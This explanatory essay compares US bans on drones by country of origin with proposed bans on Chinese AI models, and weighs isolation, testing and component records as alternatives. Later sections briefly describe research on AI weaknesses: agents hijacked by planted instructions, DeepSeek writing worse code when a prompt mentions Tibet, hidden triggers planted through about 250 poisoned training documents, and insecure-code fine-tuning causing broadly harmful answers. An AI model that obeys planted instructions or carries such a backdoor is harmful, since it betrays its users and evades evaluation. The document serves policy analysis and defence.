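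Operators can lose control of the aircraft because of these settings. In 2021, some of the same researchers used a device that exploits factory settings to send a custom-built drone back to its launch point while its operator was flying it. To prevent this, they used a similar device that replaces the settings with random ones before takeoff. In early tests, this took 38 seconds to two and a quarter minutes on average, depending on the drone. In one case, the drone's controls worked in reverse afterward.

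The team did not look for software flaws, withheld the makers' names and left out DJI, so the results can't show whether approved drones are more secure than the ones they replaced. They do show that a drone can meet every rule about origin and still ship with a publicly available password.

Other flaws are in software that several manufacturers use. In March 2026, CISA's *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026) warned of a flaw in PX4, an open-source autopilot, and listed emergency services and the defence industry among the sectors concerned. Unless someone turns on message signing, PX4 accepts commands from anyone who can reach its control link. *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. No specific drone on the Blue list is publicly known to be affected.

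Parrot, one of the first five makers on the list, has had security problems too. Entropy1110 reported in *CVE-2024-33844, Bugs in ANAFI Thermal/USA Firmware* that a malformed message could crash the control software of the ANAFI Thermal. The title also names the ANAFI USA, the model on the Blue list, but Entropy1110 tested only the Thermal. Parrot replied that an attacker would first have to connect to the drone's Wi-Fi. That makes the flaw much less serious if the password is strong.

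DJI's drones have had comparable flaws, although the audit it commissioned in 2026 found only low-risk ones. American drones are still safer in one respect, because a Chinese manufacturer under pressure from Beijing could compromise its drones through its own update channel without needing a flaw. Agencies that left DJI reduced that risk, but no published evidence shows that they also became harder targets for criminals or for Chinese hackers working without the manufacturer's help.

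### Ageing drones and the update waiver

The rule still lets shops sell approved DJI drones and parts. Gates overstated it in *Legal Report* in January 2026 by telling security managers that they could keep flying approved models but could not buy new ones or repair them with new DJI parts. But repairs will become harder once DJI stops making the existing parts, because it can't get approval for redesigned versions of those the listing covers.

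The outlook for software updates is better. On May 8, 2026, the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) extended January's waiver by two years, to at least January 1, 2029. The January waiver covered only minor software changes, which generally need no filing. The new one also covers larger changes, for which the maker must submit information and test results. Both kinds of update must still protect consumers. The office also plans to recommend that the commissioners consider adding the waiver to the rules.

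The FCC has kept open the update channel that worried CISA and the FBI in 2024. For minor changes, it mostly relies on a manufacturer that the government considers an unacceptable risk to stay within the waiver's terms. Keeping the channel open is probably still the right choice, because researchers have shown that unpatched flaws let an attacker crash DJI's drones, and nobody has publicly shown that DJI sent a malicious update.

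The waiver lets DJI send updates but does not require it to, and the company has less reason to support American customers as its sales to them shrink. The waiver does not cover hardware, so a flaw in a chip may last as long as the drone. Its wording also appears to exclude DJI's handheld cameras, which are on the Covered List but are not drones.

If a drone lasts three to five years, as the Interior Department's typically do, one that a farmer buys in December 2026 will still be flying after the waiver's guaranteed period ends. Security specialists usually advise replacing old equipment before its maker stops supporting it. The market-wide ban instead pushes DJI's customers to keep their old drones, because they can't buy DJI's latest models and many can't afford American ones.

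### Operators who already flew offline

Some users had found ways to limit what DJI could learn without giving up its drones. In August 2017, less than two weeks after the Army's order, DJI announced Local Data Mode, a setting that stops its app from using the internet. The timing suggests that worried customers sped up the feature, although one like that usually takes longer than two weeks to plan. In June 2024, DJI also removed the option for American pilots to upload their flight records to its servers.

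Bans based on origin applied regardless of the precautions operators had taken. An agency that had kept every flight offline had to stop flying its foreign drones on the same day as one that uploaded everything. If the first agency's new American drone streams video to the manufacturer's cloud, the agency shares more data with outsiders than before, although the company receiving it is subject to American courts.

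Pilots who never go online miss software fixes. The sensible compromise is to connect only to install updates, after removing stored flights from the phone. Some organisations can't rely on every pilot to follow this procedure, which is one argument for a simple ban there.

The Pentagon still isolates some drones that meet its origin rules. The Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025) requires drones that service members build from compliant parts to stay on closed networks, separate from the department's own. The department evidently doesn't treat approved parts as proof that a drone is safe to connect.

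### DJI drops its no-fly barriers

For about a decade, DJI's software stopped its drones from flying in restricted places such as airports and the area around the White House unless the pilot had permission. In January 2025, DJI replaced these barriers in the United States with warnings that pilots can easily ignore. Jalopnik's *DJI Will No Longer Stop You From Flying Your Drone Over Airports* notes that the FAA had never required the barriers.

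Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, explained the decision in an interview with The Verge, summarised by DroneXL (2025). He said that DJI had introduced the system when ordinary shops began selling drones and regulators were unprepared, and that regulators had since chosen other measures, including pilot training, airspace permissions and Remote ID. Welsh compared drones to Cessna aircraft, which don't stop their pilots from entering closed airspace. He added that the barriers were "never going to stop a bad actor", who could disable them.

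The barriers also delayed legitimate flights. About half of American urban areas lie in controlled airspace, so a roof inspector often needed permission from the FAA and then from DJI. Wayne Baker, who works with emergency services for DJI, described a search for a missing autistic child in bad weather, when there was no time for paperwork. DJI had no documented case in which a delay led to a death. The company no longer has to pay staff to handle unlocking requests day and night, though it said saving money was not the main reason for removing the barriers.

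Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, disagreed publicly. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* quotes him as saying there was "substantial evidence" that the barriers had contributed significantly to aviation safety. He was most concerned about pilots who don't know the airspace rules. Welsh's argument was about bad actors, but the barriers mainly helped people who would have strayed into closed airspace by mistake. Remote ID doesn't fully replace the barriers, because it helps the authorities find a pilot after a violation, and recreational pilots of drones under 250 grams don't have to broadcast it.

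The timing also made people suspicious. According to AOPA, an American pilots' association, DJI announced the change ten days after the Commerce Department published a notice that could have led to a ban on its drones. DJI denied any political motive. It said it had planned the change months earlier and had already made it in Europe and Britain, which is fairly good evidence against retaliation. The announcement also came days after a small DJI drone hit a plane fighting the Los Angeles wildfires, a collision that the old system, still in place, had not prevented.

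No published evidence shows that American restrictions caused DJI to drop the barriers. But the restrictions concern who makes a drone, not how it behaves near an airport, so they did nothing to preserve the barriers. If the FAA had required barriers on every drone, DJI could not have removed them, and its American competitors would have had to install them.

### Rules by origin and rules for any model

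Rules for AI models could have the same gap. A federal agency that removes DeepSeek complies with the July 2026 order, even if it gives the replacement access to every employee's email. Three other kinds of rule apply to models from any country.

Isolation means keeping a model away from data and systems it does not need. A company can run the weights on machines with no internet access, or give an agent one login instead of twenty. This works even when the developer is hostile or the user has misjudged the model. It also makes the model less useful, because an agent needs access to a mailbox to answer email.

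**Testing before deployment** means trying the model on the buyer's own tasks, including some with planted instructions, and repeating the tests for each new version. In the government's tests, American models resisted planted instructions far better than DeepSeek's, but still sometimes followed them. A required test score would therefore remove weak models from any country and keep strong ones, whereas a ban on Chinese models would remove only some of the weak ones.

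Records of a product's components help when someone later discovers a flaw in one of them. After the PX4 warning, a fire service with a list of its drones' software could have checked the same day whether it needed to turn on message signing, but one that knew only that its drones were American could not. The AI bill of materials that the House chairmen want would do the same for models, if suppliers are honest about what they used.

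| Risk | Ban on Chinese models | Isolation | Testing | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer sees users' prompts | Covers Chinese developers only | Covers any developer | Little help | Shows which services to check |
| Planted text hijacks an agent | Removes some weak models | Limits the damage | Finds weak models from any country | Little help |
| The model writes insecure code | Covers Chinese models only | Little help | Finds ordinary faults, may miss hidden triggers | Shows which products to recheck |
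| Someone has tampered with a copy | No help with other countries' models | Limits the damage | Finds known kinds of tampering | Shows where the copy came from |
| The developer withdraws a model | Forces users to switch in advance | A local copy keeps working | Little help | Shows which products depend on it |

None of these rules constrains criminals, because anyone who downloads a model's published weights can remove its safeguards.

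The best argument for banning models by country of origin is that tests can miss deliberate sabotage. The House Committee on Homeland Security warns that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Because CrowdStrike was looking for that kind of effect, it found that DeepSeek wrote worse code when a prompt mentioned Tibet. A hidden trigger on a subject nobody thought to test could go unnoticed for years.

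Hidden triggers can also get into models made outside China. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute found that about 250 planted documents in the training data were enough to make models produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared in the prompt. Any developer that trains on text from the internet could pick up such documents by accident. A developer under Beijing's influence is a more likely source of deliberate sabotage, so a defence ministry has good reason to combine a ban with the other rules. A ban adds much less protection for a company that uses a model to take inventory, one of the uses Smalley lists from the House report.

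The chairmen recommend a mix of these measures, but they propose systematic evaluations only for Chinese models. American open-weight models, which the chairmen want the government to promote, would not get the same scrutiny even if they had the same weaknesses.

### Safety research that uses Chinese models

Researchers who study why models misbehave often need the weights to examine a model's internal calculations or train it further. They can rarely do either with the strongest American models. Alibaba's Qwen models are a common choice for this work, partly because they come in many sizes. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training OpenAI's GPT-4o or a Qwen model to write insecure code could also make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Others later reproduced the effect in a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters, small enough to study on a laptop.

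The American measures in force mostly do not restrict security and safety research on Chinese models. A university laboratory that does not work for the government can download any Chinese model. In some states, device bans could affect researchers at public universities unless they have an exemption. The bill that would remove Chinese models from federal agencies includes an exception for security research, but it is unclear whether the exception would cover a study of why models deceive people.

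A larger problem could arise if Congress copied the drone law's limits on federal grant money for AI, because many academic researchers depend on such grants. Researchers could move to American open models such as Google's Gemma or Amazon's Ergo, but they would have to redo some earlier experiments before comparing results. They would also lose the ability to test Chinese models themselves. CAISI and CrowdStrike could test DeepSeek independently only because they could download it.

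Restrictions also affect how much Chinese developers gain by publishing safety tests. DJI submitted to audits, offered offline software and asked for a government review, but none of this changed its legal position. An AI developer that expects to be banned for its nationality has little reason to spend money on tests for American officials to read. A rule about conduct gives it more reason to do so. DeepSeek, for example, returned to South Korea's app stores after changing how it handled data.

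Chinese developers still have other audiences, including scientific journals and customers in countries without bans. DeepSeek added safety information to its paper on the R1 model in response to reviewers before *Nature* published it in September 2025. Pressure can also work before a ban becomes certain. DJI produced its offline mode while it could still hope to keep its government customers.

Cooperation with the developers is more fragile. Zhipu was one of very few Chinese companies to sign an international set of safety commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Eight months later, the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List. American researchers can still publish their findings for Zhipu to read, but they might need a licence to send it unpublished technical details. Someone who discovers a dangerous flaw in a Zhipu model may therefore have to either consult a lawyer before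 reporting it privately or publish it where attackers can also read it.

Days after adding Huawei to its Entity List in May 2019, the Commerce Department issued a temporary licence that let Americans report security flaws to the company. Some organisations were still overcautious. IEEE, the world's largest engineering society, barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers, then reversed itself within days after Commerce clarified the rules. Publishing a clear exemption for safety testing and reporting flaws with any new AI restriction would avoid many of these problems.

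There are also good reasons to limit cooperation. In their September advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that the Chinese government probably knew what the six accused developers were doing. An American laboratory that shares its methods for finding dangerous abilities with one of those developers might help it build those abilities. Telling a developer about a flaw in its own model carries less of this risk and is most useful before release, when the developer can still repair every copy.

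### The habits that drone buyers learned

Because of the drone bans, American buyers now ask who made a product and its parts, which few did before 2017. Military assessors now open drones to check, and companies that relied on Chinese batteries or motors have had to look for other suppliers. These practices reduce the risks from hostile manufacturers and wartime supply cut-offs.

They also encouraged people to treat drones on an approved list as needing no further checks. DCMA recounts how the officials who control a military flying range decided which drones to admit, "if it's on the Blue List, I let them fly it". That rule is workable for a busy range, but a drone can be on the list even if its operator hasn't changed the password or installed the last update. Colonel Thomas himself says that trust should keep growing after certification instead of being settled once.

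The bans displaced precautions about how drones were used. The Interior Department kept its aircraft grounded long after its own reviewers had judged its security measures adequate. Police forces that had set up offline procedures for DJI drones had to start again with new equipment. Laws that only require buyers to choose a drone from an approved country give them little reason to rebuild those procedures.
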